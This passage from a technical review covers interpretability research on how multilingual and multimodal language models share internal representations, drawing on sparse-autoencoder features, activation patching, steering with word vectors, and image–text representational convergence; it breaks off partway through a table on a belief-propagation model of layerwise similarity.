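Overlap and entropy scores only record which features are active. A feature could be active in several languages but affect the output in only one of them, or in none. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, using features that appear when a model is about to translate. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, with sparse autoencoders of about 16,000 features per layer.

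They first searched for features in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either language. To qualify, a feature had to be strongly and frequently active, and switching it off had to move the hidden state in a consistent direction. In each model, 22 features met these conditions in all four settings; the identical count is a coincidence.

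The researchers then set each feature to zero or doubled it at the last token of the prompt, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. A feature that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when set to zero. In each model, they found only one feature that clearly had both effects in all four settings, at layer 10 of 26 in Gemma 2 and layer 20 of 34 in Gemma 3.

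Nguyen and colleagues also tested these two features on 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, drawn from English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature improved translation in every combination, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and setting it to zero always made translation worse. In Gemma 3, the effects were in the expected directions in every combination except Arabic to English with Arabic instructions.

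The features seem to have more control over whether the model translates at all than over which words it chooses. When asked to translate English into Chinese, Gemma 2 failed to produce Chinese text 35.6% of the time. Doubling the feature lowered the failure rate to 21.9%, and setting it to zero raised the rate to 52.9%. When the model failed, it sometimes summarised the text or responded to it in English.

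The results for the remaining features are less uniform than the conclusion of Nguyen and colleagues implies. In Gemma 3, six other features had effects in the expected directions in all four original settings, although most of these effects were small and some may be noise. Setting another feature, at layer 12, to zero reduced translation quality by 10 to 20 points in all four settings, so translation clearly depended on it. It did not count as a translation switch because doubling it also made translation worse. In Gemma 2, no other feature had the expected effects in all four settings, so the case against relying on recurrence is stronger for that model.

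This is a problem for the paragraph overlaps in Haiku and the entropy scores in the mixture study, because both may include many features that have little effect on the output. It matters less for the "small" example, because Lindsey and colleagues tested what the features did in each language. They also swapped whole groups of features, whereas Nguyen and colleagues changed one at a time. Several features that each do little could have a large effect together, especially if the autoencoder has split one direction in the model among them.

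## Moving internal states from one language to another

Sparse features only approximate a hidden state. Activation patching avoids the approximation by copying the whole state from a run in one language into a run in another. If a model is about to write "lemon" in Chinese, a state copied from a German prompt might make it write "book" in Chinese instead. In that case, the later layers must be able to use the German state much as they use the state it replaced, which similarity between the two states can't show on its own.

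A successful copy does not show which part of the state had the effect or where in the network the model computed that part. The location matters because researchers have used copying to work out whether a model determines the language of its answer before the content.

### Translating one word with another word's state

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations of single words and a sixth word to translate. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to start the answer. If the word was "cloud" and the target language was French, that token should be "nu", the beginning of "nuage".

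One prompt in each test asked for a German word in Italian, and the other asked for a different French word in Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state of the final quotation mark from the German–Italian prompt into the French–Chinese one, at one layer at a time. If the German word meant "book" and the French word meant "lemon", the typical answers were:

| Layer of the copy (0 to 31) | Answer | Meaning |
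|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the copy |
| 12–16 | limone | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | "Book" in Italian |

At layer 12, the copied state specifies Italian but not yet the concept. The copy leaves the French word earlier in the prompt unchanged, and later layers get the concept from that word, so the model writes "lemon" in Italian. From about layer 16, the copied state also contains the concept.

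Before layer 12, the quotation mark seems only to indicate where the answer goes. Dumas and colleagues copied its state from prompts that mixed random words and languages, so the model had no translation task to infer. Copying the state at layers 0 to 11 did not reduce accuracy.

None of these copies produced "book" in Chinese. To get that answer, the researchers copied the states at the last token of the word to be translated, at every layer from a chosen one to the top. This worked when the chosen layer was between 0 and 15. The model can therefore combine a concept from one prompt with an output language from another.

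### Averaging a concept over five languages

A model could produce "book" in Chinese from a German state without having a language-neutral concept, by representing the word as German and then using a mechanism specific to translating German into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging the states for one concept over five prompts, which had German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs and each had a different output language. They then inserted the average into a prompt for translating French into Chinese.

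If five languages each encode "book" with a strength of 10 along their own direction, at right angles to the others, the average of the five states has a strength of only 2 along each direction. A mechanism for translating German would then receive a fifth of its usual input, mixed with four signals it can't use. If they all encode "book" along one shared direction, the average keeps the full strength of 10, while the differences between languages partly cancel.

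Averaging states across language pairs made the correct Chinese word more probable than using a state from a single pair. Averaging over five sets of example words within one language pair brought no such improvement, so the benefit came from combining languages. The result was the same in larger and newer models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B. This is good evidence against separate mechanisms for each language pair.

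However, the main test is flawed because Chinese was one of the five input languages, so the average included a state for the word the model had to produce. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this problem by leaving English and both languages of the translation out of the average. They tested 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM 1.7B, using 256 pairs of nouns and up to 42 language pairs per average. For most translations, the model was at least as accurate with the average as it was normally, even early in training.

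Reading the answers showed that some of the improvement did not reflect better translation. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. EuroLLM normally chose "avocado", but after averaging it chose "attorney", the answer in the test data. Most other languages do not share this ambiguity, so averaging across languages strengthens the meaning their words have in common. That supports a shared concept, but the higher score partly reflects which meaning the test counted as correct.

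Averaging would also be harmless if the model converted every word into English, since all five states would then contain the same English word. As a control, Körner and colleagues inserted states from prompts that copied English words. For Chinese and Russian output, these states worked no better than the averages without English, and sometimes worse. This is some evidence against an English intermediate step, although a state from one language pair is also noisier than an average over many.

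The shared states are useful beyond translation. When Dumas and colleagues inserted averages of these states into prompts that asked for a definition, Llama 2 wrote definitions about as close to the dictionary's as the ones it wrote when given the word itself. But they tested only simple objects that can be pictured. A concept that few languages have a word for, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), might behave differently.

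### Four kinds of donor state

A copied state contains the content of a sentence along with general information about the task, and either could improve a translation. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer separated the two. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri. The prompt ended with the name of the output language and a colon. At one layer at a time, they replaced or adjusted the colon's state in the failing run, using four kinds of donor:

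- Matched: the state from the successful run on the same sentence.
- Shuffled: the state from a successful run on a different sentence.
- Mean: the average state over all successful runs, scaled to the usual length.
- Mean difference: the average successful state minus the average failing state, which they added to the existing state instead of replacing it.

Only the matched donor contains the content of the particular sentence, so an effect that all four produce must come from something else.

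The study used 22 translation contrasts. In seven, both directions had the same output language, so copying an internal state could improve the content but not switch the language. Nine had the same input language but differed in output language, and six differed in both. Another nine contrasts used multiple-choice questions about a passage that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another.

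In six of the translation contrasts, only the successful run had English as its output language. For these, Qian and Scherrer measured how much closer the new output was to a reference translation in English, using chrF++, a score out of 100 for shared words and letter sequences:

| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
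| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

A state from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, so copying a state at these layers switches the output to English without supplying content. Adding one fixed direction is enough to cause the switch.

The matched donor overtook the shuffled one at layer 17, with a gain of 36.1 compared with 31.8. In the contrasts with a single output language, the matched donor improved translations by 1.8 points at that layer, while the shuffled donor worsened them by 2.4. These effects are small, but we would expect their opposite signs if the state had begun to carry the content of a particular sentence.

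The reading questions gave a much larger effect. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled donor, it levelled off at 0.26, about chance for four options. But unlike the control that Ravisankar and colleagues used, a shuffled donor usually has a different answer letter, so the matched state may have supplied only the letter. The translation results are therefore better evidence that meaning arrives at layer 17.

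When the donor's output language was not English, it replaced the failing run's language less often and mostly in later layers, around 22 to 24. When the donor's output language was Chinese and the failing run's was Khmer, up to 44% of outputs switched to Chinese. For closely related languages, the highest rates were 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The estimate of layer 24 for related languages is therefore based on only a few successful switches.

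### Other models and the mismatch with sparse features

Qian and Scherrer found the same sequence in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The boundary was less sharp in Llama, where the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13. At layer 13, the matched donor was already better than the shuffled one by 0.7 points, out of an effect of about 47.

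Sparse features did not reproduce the switch to English. In Gemma, the 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of the direction from the average failing state to the average successful one at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch happens. When the researchers removed features for the original language, added features for English, or did both, at most 5% of outputs were in English, no more than without any intervention. The matched, mean and mean-difference donors produced English 76% to 97% of the time.

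For the closely related pairs Nynorsk and Swedish, and Ukrainian and Russian, 50 features at layers 24 and 25 accounted for 91% to 95% of the direction between the two languages, but changing them did not switch the language. This is weak evidence against the features, because even copying the whole state switched the language in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% normally. The choice of language may depend on other tokens, such as those in the example translations, which copying the state does not change.

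Adding features also failed to produce English in Qwen, but Qwen's autoencoder reconstructed hidden states much less accurately than Gemma's did. Llama's was too inaccurate to justify running the test. The mismatch may therefore come from these particular autoencoders, especially since groups of transcoder features did change the output language in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Grammar in fifteen languages

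Copying a whole state cannot show whether two languages encode one grammatical property along the same direction. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this by replacing only a small part of the state. They studied three constructions:

- Number agreement: "the man near the cabinet is" and "the men near the cabinet are".
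- Pronoun gender: "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she".
- Missing objects: "I know that she saw the", where an object has to follow, and "I know what she saw", where it does not.

For each construction, language, layer and position in the sentence, they trained a single direction a, of length 1, so that the following replacement changed the model's answer:

b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here b is the state from one sentence and s is the state from its counterpart. For example, if b = (3, 4), s = (−2, 7) and a = (1, 0), then b′ = (−2, 4), which takes its first entry from s and keeps the second entry of b.

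The researchers then used a direction trained on English to swap states between two Italian sentences and checked whether "è" ("is") became "sono" ("are"). This test transfers only the direction between languages, not the states, so it is a causal version of training a probe on one language and applying it to another.

They tested four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters on fifteen languages in total, with number agreement tested in twelve, pronoun gender in thirteen and missing objects in seven. Directions worked best in the language they were trained on but also had clear effects in other languages. Those effects were significantly larger than those in two controls, one with unrelated words as the possible answers and one with a different construction.

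Directions worked better between languages with similar grammar, for all three constructions and at every position tested, so grammatical sharing is a matter of degree. Similar languages also tend to share more tokens and related words, and the study could not separate these causes. Shared tokens cannot fully explain the result, because directions also carried over between languages with different scripts. In mGPT, the one model with public training data, the amount of training text in a language was a weak predictor of sharing for two of the constructions but correlated fairly strongly with it for pronoun gender.

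A component can have the same effect in several languages even if its internal states are not similar across them. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) identified an attention head in layer 14 of Llama 3 8B that influences whether the noun or the adjective comes first in a translation. Replacing the head's output with its average for another output language shifted the model's prediction slightly towards the other word order if the two languages had different orders, and changed little if they had the same one. Yet the head's average outputs were no more similar for languages with the same word order than for languages with different ones. The effects were small and did not appear when German was the original output language, but they suggest that a similarity measure can miss a shared function.

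### Where information is usable and where the model computed it

Most of these experiments change the state of one token, so the first layer where copying a state works is the layer where the information becomes usable at that token. The model may have computed the information much earlier at another token and moved it by attention. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly describes activation patching as a way to find where signals start to affect behaviour, including places that only route or combine them.

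In word-translation experiments by Dumas and colleagues on Llama 2, the concept "book" enters the state of the final quotation mark at around layers 16 to 20. But copying states at the word's token works only if the copy starts by layer 15, because later layers no longer move information from that token to the quotation mark. The concept must therefore be present at the word's token before it becomes usable at the end of the prompt.

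It is unclear how much earlier the concept is available at the word than at the quotation mark. Copying the word's states from layer 0 onward succeeds, but this does not show that the concept exists at layer 0, because the copy also replaces all the later states, including those that contain the finished concept. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 7B had mostly combined the pieces of a word by layers 2 to 6, so the concept could be available at the word about ten layers before it reaches the quotation mark. However, the model may identify a word before it represents the word's meaning.

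The grammar experiments also show information moving between tokens. Changing grammatical number had an effect at "man" in the early layers, at the middle of the sentence in the middle layers, and at the last token before the verb in the late layers. If Boguraev and colleagues had tested only the last token, number would have seemed to emerge only in the late layers.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar delay when models recall facts such as the capital of France. The researchers added noise to the subject's tokens and then restored parts of the original computation. In EuroLLM 9B, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token helped recover the answer. But blocking the final token's attention to the subject did the most damage in the later layers. EuroLLM therefore does important processing of the subject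 well before the final token uses the result.

Similarly, the content of a sentence becomes usable at the final colon in layer 17 of Gemma, but Gemma may have worked out that content earlier, at the sentence's own tokens. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge this limit. The one-layer gap between the switch to English and the content only measures when each arrives at the colon, so it does not show that the model chooses a language before it understands the sentence.

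### Whether language comes before content

The two main studies seem to conflict even on the order in which information arrives at the last token. In Llama 2, the output language became usable before the concept. In Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.1, the output language came before the content when it was English, but after it for other languages.

Part of the difference comes from the languages tested. In the word-translation experiment, the language that switched early was Italian. Qian and Scherrer found early switches for English and other widely used languages in Latin script, which would include Italian. They found late switches mainly for languages in other scripts and for closely related languages.

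The studies also differ in how success was measured. Dumas and colleagues looked only at the next token, while Qian and Scherrer let the model write a full translation and checked its language. Qian and Scherrer's copy changed one state before the first word, and the model could still draw on the original prompt for every later word. That prompt named the original language and gave five examples in it. A switch to Swedish might therefore affect the first word and then fade, especially if the original language was Nynorsk, which is similar to Swedish.

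*Separating Syntax from Language* supports this explanation. It also measured only the next token, in three models and three sets of sentences. In one example, Llama 3 8B was translating "the green car" into French and was about to write "voiture", the word after the article. The researchers copied in states from a prompt for translating "the red chair" into Dutch. Starting at layer 14, the copied states made the model write "verte", French for "green", as if it were using Dutch word order but still writing in French. Starting at layer 17, it wrote "groene", Dutch for "green", and starting at layer 19, "rode", Dutch for "red".

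On average, the effect on language peaked before the effect on content in all nine combinations of model and sentence type. Some of these used Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Turkish, so the early effect on language is probably not limited to languages like Italian, although an average could hide exceptions. The evidence for a separate word-order stage is weaker. Word order changed on its own before the language did in eight combinations, but the average change in probability was at most 0.10, and close to zero in mGPT.

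The last token may therefore receive a request for Russian in the middle layers, while the model turns the content into Russian words only near the output. This is consistent with the logit lens results, in which Cyrillic tokens had little probability in Gemma before layer 24. The early "English default" could have a similar explanation, because the donor prompts asked for English and their states could have transferred that request. The case for a default therefore depends on two other findings: switches to other languages were weaker and came later, and English words appeared through the lens during translation into Nynorsk.

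Fierro and colleagues found another order in fact recall, in which the last token's state gains the relation first, then the output language, and finally the answer. They copied this state from the English prompt "France's capital is" into Spanish prompts. When they copied it at middle layers into a prompt asking for the official language of France, the model could answer "París", so the state contained the relation "capital of" but not yet the output language. At later layers, copying it into a prompt about Germany's capital could produce the English spelling "Berlin" instead of "Berlín", which suggests that the state then contained the output language but not yet the answer.

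Dumas and colleagues describe this order as the opposite of their own, but the relation in a factual question corresponds to the instruction to translate, not to the concept being translated. In both tasks, the last token receives the output language before the answer. The order does not hold in mT5, which has a separate encoder for the input. There, Fierro and colleagues found that the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers. They suggest that mT5 does not need to collect them in stages because its decoder can read the encoder's finished states at every layer.

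## Sums, code, pictures and sound

A model can receive the same content not only in different languages but also as a sum in digits, a line of Python, a photograph or a recording. Wu and colleagues applied their semantic hub hypothesis to these kinds of data too. They again looked for similar middle-layer states for inputs that share a meaning, and for states close to English words.

### Sums in digits and in words

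They used expressions such as "5+3" and "7*8", in which the second number has one digit and the result has at most two. These limits give 846 sums and 277 products. They wrote each expression in digits and in English, then calculated the cosine similarity between every digit version and every English version at each layer.

| Pair | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | "5+3" and "five plus three" | 1,123 |
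| Same value | "5+3" and "two plus six" | 13,293 |
| Different value | "5+3" and "four plus nine" | 1,247,836 |

Exact translations had high similarity, but this is weak evidence of shared meaning. The starting vectors for "5" and "five" are already close, so adding up the symbols' vectors would also give a high score. "5+3" and "two plus six" have no number in common, so extra similarity between them could come from the value 8, which the model would have to compute. Wu and colleagues found that pairs with the same value were more similar than pairs with different values.

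The same-value group isolates shared value less well than this example suggests. The three counts add up to 1,123 more than the number of possible pairs, because the 13,293 includes the exact translations. Of the other 12,170 pairs, 6,648 consist of two sums. Since the second number is between 1 and 9, two sums with the same value have first numbers at most 8 apart. "52+7" and "fifty-one plus eight" both start with a number in the fifties, so they would look more alike than a random pair even if the model never did the addition. A fairer baseline would use near misses, such as "52+7" and "fifty-one plus nine".

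Exact translations had a large lead over other pairs in the early and middle layers, which then gradually shrank to almost nothing. For English and Chinese sentences, the lead was clearest in the middle layers. The lead may peak earlier for sums because their symbols start out similar and there is less to combine.

Wu and colleagues also gave models incomplete equations, such as "8=5+", and compared the logit lens probabilities of "3" and "three". The two were about equally probable until around layer 25, where the digit became more probable. By contrast, English words were substantially more probable than Chinese ones in Llama 3's later middle layers.

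### Code, logical notation, pictures and sound

A line of code rarely has an exact English equivalent, so for Python the researchers tested only whether hidden states were close to English words. After a comma in a list, the hidden states in Llama 2's middle layers were closer on average to "and" than to the next item in the program. This average covered 6,923 commas, and "or" and "not" were less probable than "and". For 540 function arguments, the hidden states in the early and middle layers were closer to the argument's name, such as "start", than to its value in the program, such as 0. But "start" is not a translation of "0". The results show that English words can be read from the hidden states while the model processes code, but not that two inputs with the same meaning share a representation.

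The experiment on logical notation has a better control. It paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formal structures that list the seller, the recipient and the object. For 2,233 sentences, Wu and colleagues swapped the two names in the structure, which made Evelyn the seller without changing the words. The sentence was still closer to the correct structure than to the swapped one, even when they also shuffled the order of the parts. Shared words can't explain this result. But BLOOM did little better than chance.

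The picture experiments used LLaVA and Chameleon, two 7-billion-parameter models that split an image into patches and process a token for each patch alongside the text. Across 1,000 photographs, an image and its caption had more similar hidden states than mismatched pairs. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the closest word in its whole vocabulary was the right colour for just over 20% of patches at the best layers. In ordinary photographs, LLaVA's patches also matched the names of the objects they showed. Chameleon's did so at only one middle layer, and not significantly.

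SALMONN, a model for sound and text, gave a similar result for 1,000 ten-second recordings with labels such as "duck quacking". In its intermediate layers, the representations of matching recordings and labels were more similar than those of mismatched ones.

### Steering with English words

To find out whether the models use these similarities, Wu and colleagues changed hidden states with vectors taken from English words:

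| Input | Intervention | Model and layer | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | Make the next number one smaller | Llama 3, layer 25; Llama 2, layer 30 | Over 90% of 846 sums |
| Code | Add "start" and subtract "end", to turn range(end) into range(0, end) | Llama 2, layer 17 | 67% of 159 calls |
| Pictures | Replace the patches of one colour using the word for another | Chameleon, from a chosen layer upwards | Over 80% of 48 cases |
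| Sound | Add one animal's name and subtract another's | SALMONN, layer 13 | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" moved in the expected direction |

In the first experiment, a model that would have written "4=1+3" wrote "4=1+2+1". Once the model had written "2", the equation needed "+1" to balance, whatever caused the 2, so the "+1" is doubtful evidence for Wu and colleagues' view that the intervention affected the model's reasoning. The more relevant finding is that a vector from English phrases such as "Eight equals to five plus" could change a digit. But layers 25 and 30 are late in these models, so the vector may have acted on the choice of the next token rather than on a shared idea of quantity.

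The colour experiment controls for a bias towards the inserted word. Each image contained two colours, and the researchers changed the patches of only one. A trial succeeded only if the model named both the new colour and the untouched one. This is good evidence that Chameleon's later layers can use an English word's vector in place of a picture's hidden state. It doesn't show that the original state was similar to that vector, and nobody tested the reverse by inserting a picture's state into text.

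### Pictures and captions in separate networks

In these experiments, one model processed both kinds of input, and the same later layers had to use the results. Resemblance between two separate networks is a weaker relation. The hidden states of an image network and a text model usually differ in length, and their entries have no common meaning, so we can't copy a state from one to the other without first learning a conversion. We can still test for neighbourhood similarity, which means that photographs close together in one network have captions close together in the other.

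In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared text models with image networks, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. Text models that were better at predicting text had neighbourhoods more like those of image networks. Huh and colleagues suggest that pictures and text are both projections of one underlying world, and that few representations of it work well for many tasks, so networks should become more alike as they learn more tasks. They acknowledge that this convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, conveys the shape of an object but not its colour.

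Huh and colleagues looked mainly at whole networks. To find the layers that match best, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text and images*, used photographs with five human captions each, which they joined into one description. They took DeepSeek-V3's hidden states for the descriptions at a relative depth of about 0.6, where translations matched best, and compared them with every layer of two image networks. These are the lowest values of the Information Imbalance, where lower means better prediction:

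| Image network | Captions predict images | Images predict captions | Best image layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-large | 0.10 | 0.30 | Last |
| image-gpt-large | 0.40 | 0.60 | About 40% of the way through |

These are the same image layers at which different photographs of one class were most similar. The best layer therefore seems to depend on how the image network processes pictures, not on the text model. In DeepSeek-V3, the match levelled off after a depth of 0.6, so the exact choice of text layer matters less.

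Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared every layer of the image model DINOv3 with every layer of the text model Qwen3-8B. Layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, both late in their networks, agreed most. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the hidden states of the text models they tested have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

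Both studies also tested CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained together to match images with captions. The two encoders resembled each other less than some networks that had never been trained together. CLIP's lowest Information Imbalance was about 0.25, compared with 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens of text, but Acevedo and colleagues found the same ordering on descriptions short enough to fit. CLIP's text encoder is much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which could explain part of the difference. Size alone doesn't ensure a close match, though, because image-gpt, the largest image network in the study, matched captions worst.

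### The criticisms of 2026

After correcting for inflated scores, Gröger and colleagues found a clear trend towards convergence only in nearest neighbours. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks come to have the same neighbours for each item but not the same distances between items. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks with the same distances must also have the same neighbours. Video and text showed a similar pattern, but only with the larger video networks.

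Their division between local and global agreement is still open to question. A later paper by You and colleagues applied the same correction and found global agreement too, as long as distances were ignored. A further test also required the networks to agree on the cosine similarity of linked items, within a set tolerance. At the global scale, 196 of 204 pairs of networks still agreed more than chance predicts at a tolerance of 0.001, and 123 did at 0.0001. The agreement was weak at these tolerances and depended less on model size.

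Koepke and colleagues raise a more damaging objection to claims of full convergence. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, an image network and a text model agreed far less as the collection grew. A fall alone would prove little, because finding the same ten neighbours among millions of items is much harder. But two text models, or two image networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. So networks that process the same kind of data can agree on fine detail, but image and text networks mostly don't.

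When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same at every collection size. Even the score of 0.008 for ten neighbours among 15 million items is about 12,000 times the score expected by chance. The two networks are clearly related, but mostly in how they group items into broad categories.

Missing information in the captions explains only part of the disagreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a model's representation of a caption reflects both the scene and the peculiarities of that caption. If the captions were the main problem, longer ones should help. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between image and text networks was then 83% to 92% of that between image networks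 when measured by CKA, which emphasises the strongest directions of variation, but only 51% to 58% by a measure that ranks all the distances between items.

The three strongest directions alone gave a rank correlation of 0.75 between the two kinds of network. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55. Each network's agreement with its own full representation kept rising as these directions were added, so they contained more than noise. The two kinds of network seem to encode detail reliably but arrange it differently.

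Another criticism concerns the pairing of images with captions, because a picture can have many captions and a caption can fit many pictures. The usual score fell when the data included 11 captions per image or 12 images per caption. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a fault of the measure, since a picture's nearest neighbour may be another picture with the same caption.

It is less clear whether better text models still become more like image networks. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer followed this trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst and colleagues recovered the trend by using better captions. Across 21 text models, the correlation between accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and similarity to DINOv3 was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed human ones. Performance on maths problems did not correlate significantly with similarity.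 However, they measured similarity using ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so the trend they recovered concerns coarse agreement.

The evidence supports a shared arrangement of broad categories, well above chance and strongest in particular layers, but not one common representation in full detail. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a theorem about networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a scene from another. If two kinds of data depict the same world, and the paired views correspond to the same states of that world, the networks' best solutions match except for a rotation. Ordinary text models learn by predicting tokens instead, which may be why they match image networks only partly.

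### Neurons for a face and a written name

CLIP also provides a well-known example of convergence inside a single network. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its name. One of them, neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-based CLIP image encoder, responds to Halle Berry. By comparison, a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to human faces in general.

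The name is a picture of written letters, which the image encoder processes as pixels. The neuron therefore responds to different kinds of image, rather than to an image and a text token. It can also respond to more than one subject. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds to Mike Pence too, but more weakly.

### When image tokens match words

Many vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model that was trained separately. A small network called a projector converts the encoder's output into image tokens for the language model. The resemblance between separate networks may help explain why this works with so little training. Researchers disagree about the layer at which image tokens begin to match words.

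*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that image representations come to match text representations late in the network. The researchers trained only the projector, then applied sparse autoencoders built for text to the image tokens. The autoencoders' approximation error, the number of active features and the match in meaning all settled around layer 18 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

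In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) found a match much earlier in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They took the hidden state for a word such as "Jupiter", then adjusted a grey image until its state at the same layer pointed in a similar direction. If GPT-5 could recognise the subject of the resulting image, they counted this as evidence that the word and its picture had matching representations.

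At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the images for animals, 70% for seasons and about half for activities. It had been told the category, which makes the result for seasons less impressive because there are only four. Without the category, it reliably recognised only the animals. Images for famous people and nationalities were not recognisable at any layer, though this could be because the search failed rather than because there was no shared representation.

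Optimised images can match a hidden state without resembling anything natural, so ordinary photographs are a useful check. In Gemma's early and late layers, the word "apple" was closer to photographs of apples than to photographs of oranges, and the reverse was true for "orange". In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were closer to random noise than to either fruit. The optimised images also became unrecognisable at layers 15 and 20. InternVL 3 8B had no such range of layers, so the effect may be specific to Gemma or to how the measure works on it.

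*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting depths. Earlier methods often compared image tokens with the model's input or output vectors for single vocabulary items. Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with the hidden states of words in nearly 3 million captions, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words described the image patch or something related to it.

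Across 15 vision-language models and all the layers tested, 68% of image tokens had a suitable match. The logit lens found a match for only 24%, and a comparison with input vectors found one for 32%. All three methods were judged by the same lenient rule, which accepted a word even if it described something elsewhere in the picture. In nine models in which only the projector had been trained, most image tokens were readable from the first layer onwards, including in models that used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text.

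Image tokens entering the language model tended to be closest to text states from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. These depths are approximate because Krojer and colleagues stored text states from only eight layers. Still, the result helps explain a match at layer 1. By then, the image has passed through the whole image encoder, while a word has barely been processed. Image tokens can therefore enter with content that text tokens acquire only after several layers.

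Image tokens also contain information that is hard to express as a word. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) found directions for a patch's position as well as for the type of object, and each kind was more common in some layers and models than in others. Two image tokens can therefore match the same word but differ in position, which matters for a question about where something is. Krojer and colleagues did not test how the readable content affects a model's answers. The colour experiment on Chameleon did, but only for four colours in very simple images.

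## Why the meeting point often lies in the middle layers

In most of the language models described so far, the hidden states of translations and paraphrases are most similar somewhere between the input and the output. The informal explanation is that a model converts words in one language into a representation of their meaning, then converts that representation into a word in a particular language. Doshi and colleagues turned this idea into a theory that predicts how similarity changes from layer to layer. They tested it on artificial languages, where they knew exactly what two sentences had in common.

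### Two languages with the same upper grammar

The artificial languages come from grammars in which a top symbol expands into several lower symbols, and each of these expands again, down to the lowest level, which consists of tokens. Two languages share the symbols and rules of the upper levels but have different ones in the lower levels. To make a translation pair, the researchers build the upper part of a tree once and complete it separately with each language's lower rules.

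Suppose there are only two levels of rules, and the top symbol expands into N and V in both languages. In language A, N becomes "x y" and V becomes "z x". In language B, N becomes "p q" and V becomes "q r". After reading "x y" in language A, a model can predict the next token in three steps:

1. Up: "x y" must come from N.
2. Down: V comes after N.
3. Down: V starts with "z".

After "p q" in language B, the first two steps again give N and V, and only the third gives a different result, "q". The two computations therefore have the same intermediate results.

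In the full grammars each symbol has several possible expansions, so a model can only assign probabilities to the hidden symbols. The belief propagation algorithm calculates these probabilities exactly, and no other method predicts the next token better on average. The algorithm passes lists of probabilities, called beliefs, up the tree from the tokens and then down towards the next token. With L levels of rules, this takes L − 1 steps up and L steps down, or 2L − 1 in total.

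### Seven steps for four levels

The theory assumes that each layer performs one step and adds the new belief to the hidden state. Upward beliefs stay there until the downward pass has used them, and then halve in strength at every step. Doshi and colleagues chose this rate because it matched trained transformers best, although other rates gave a similar overall pattern.

The table shows the sequence for L = 4 when the two languages share levels 2 and 3 but each has its own level 1 and tokens. An upward arrow marks a belief about text already read, and a downward arrow marks one about what comes next. The last column is a rough calculation of how much of the hidden state's squared length concerns shared levels, assuming all beliefs start at the same length.

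| Step | New belief | Contents of the hidden state | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ↑1 | ↑1 | 0 |
| 2 | ↑2 | ↑1, ↑2 | 0.50 |
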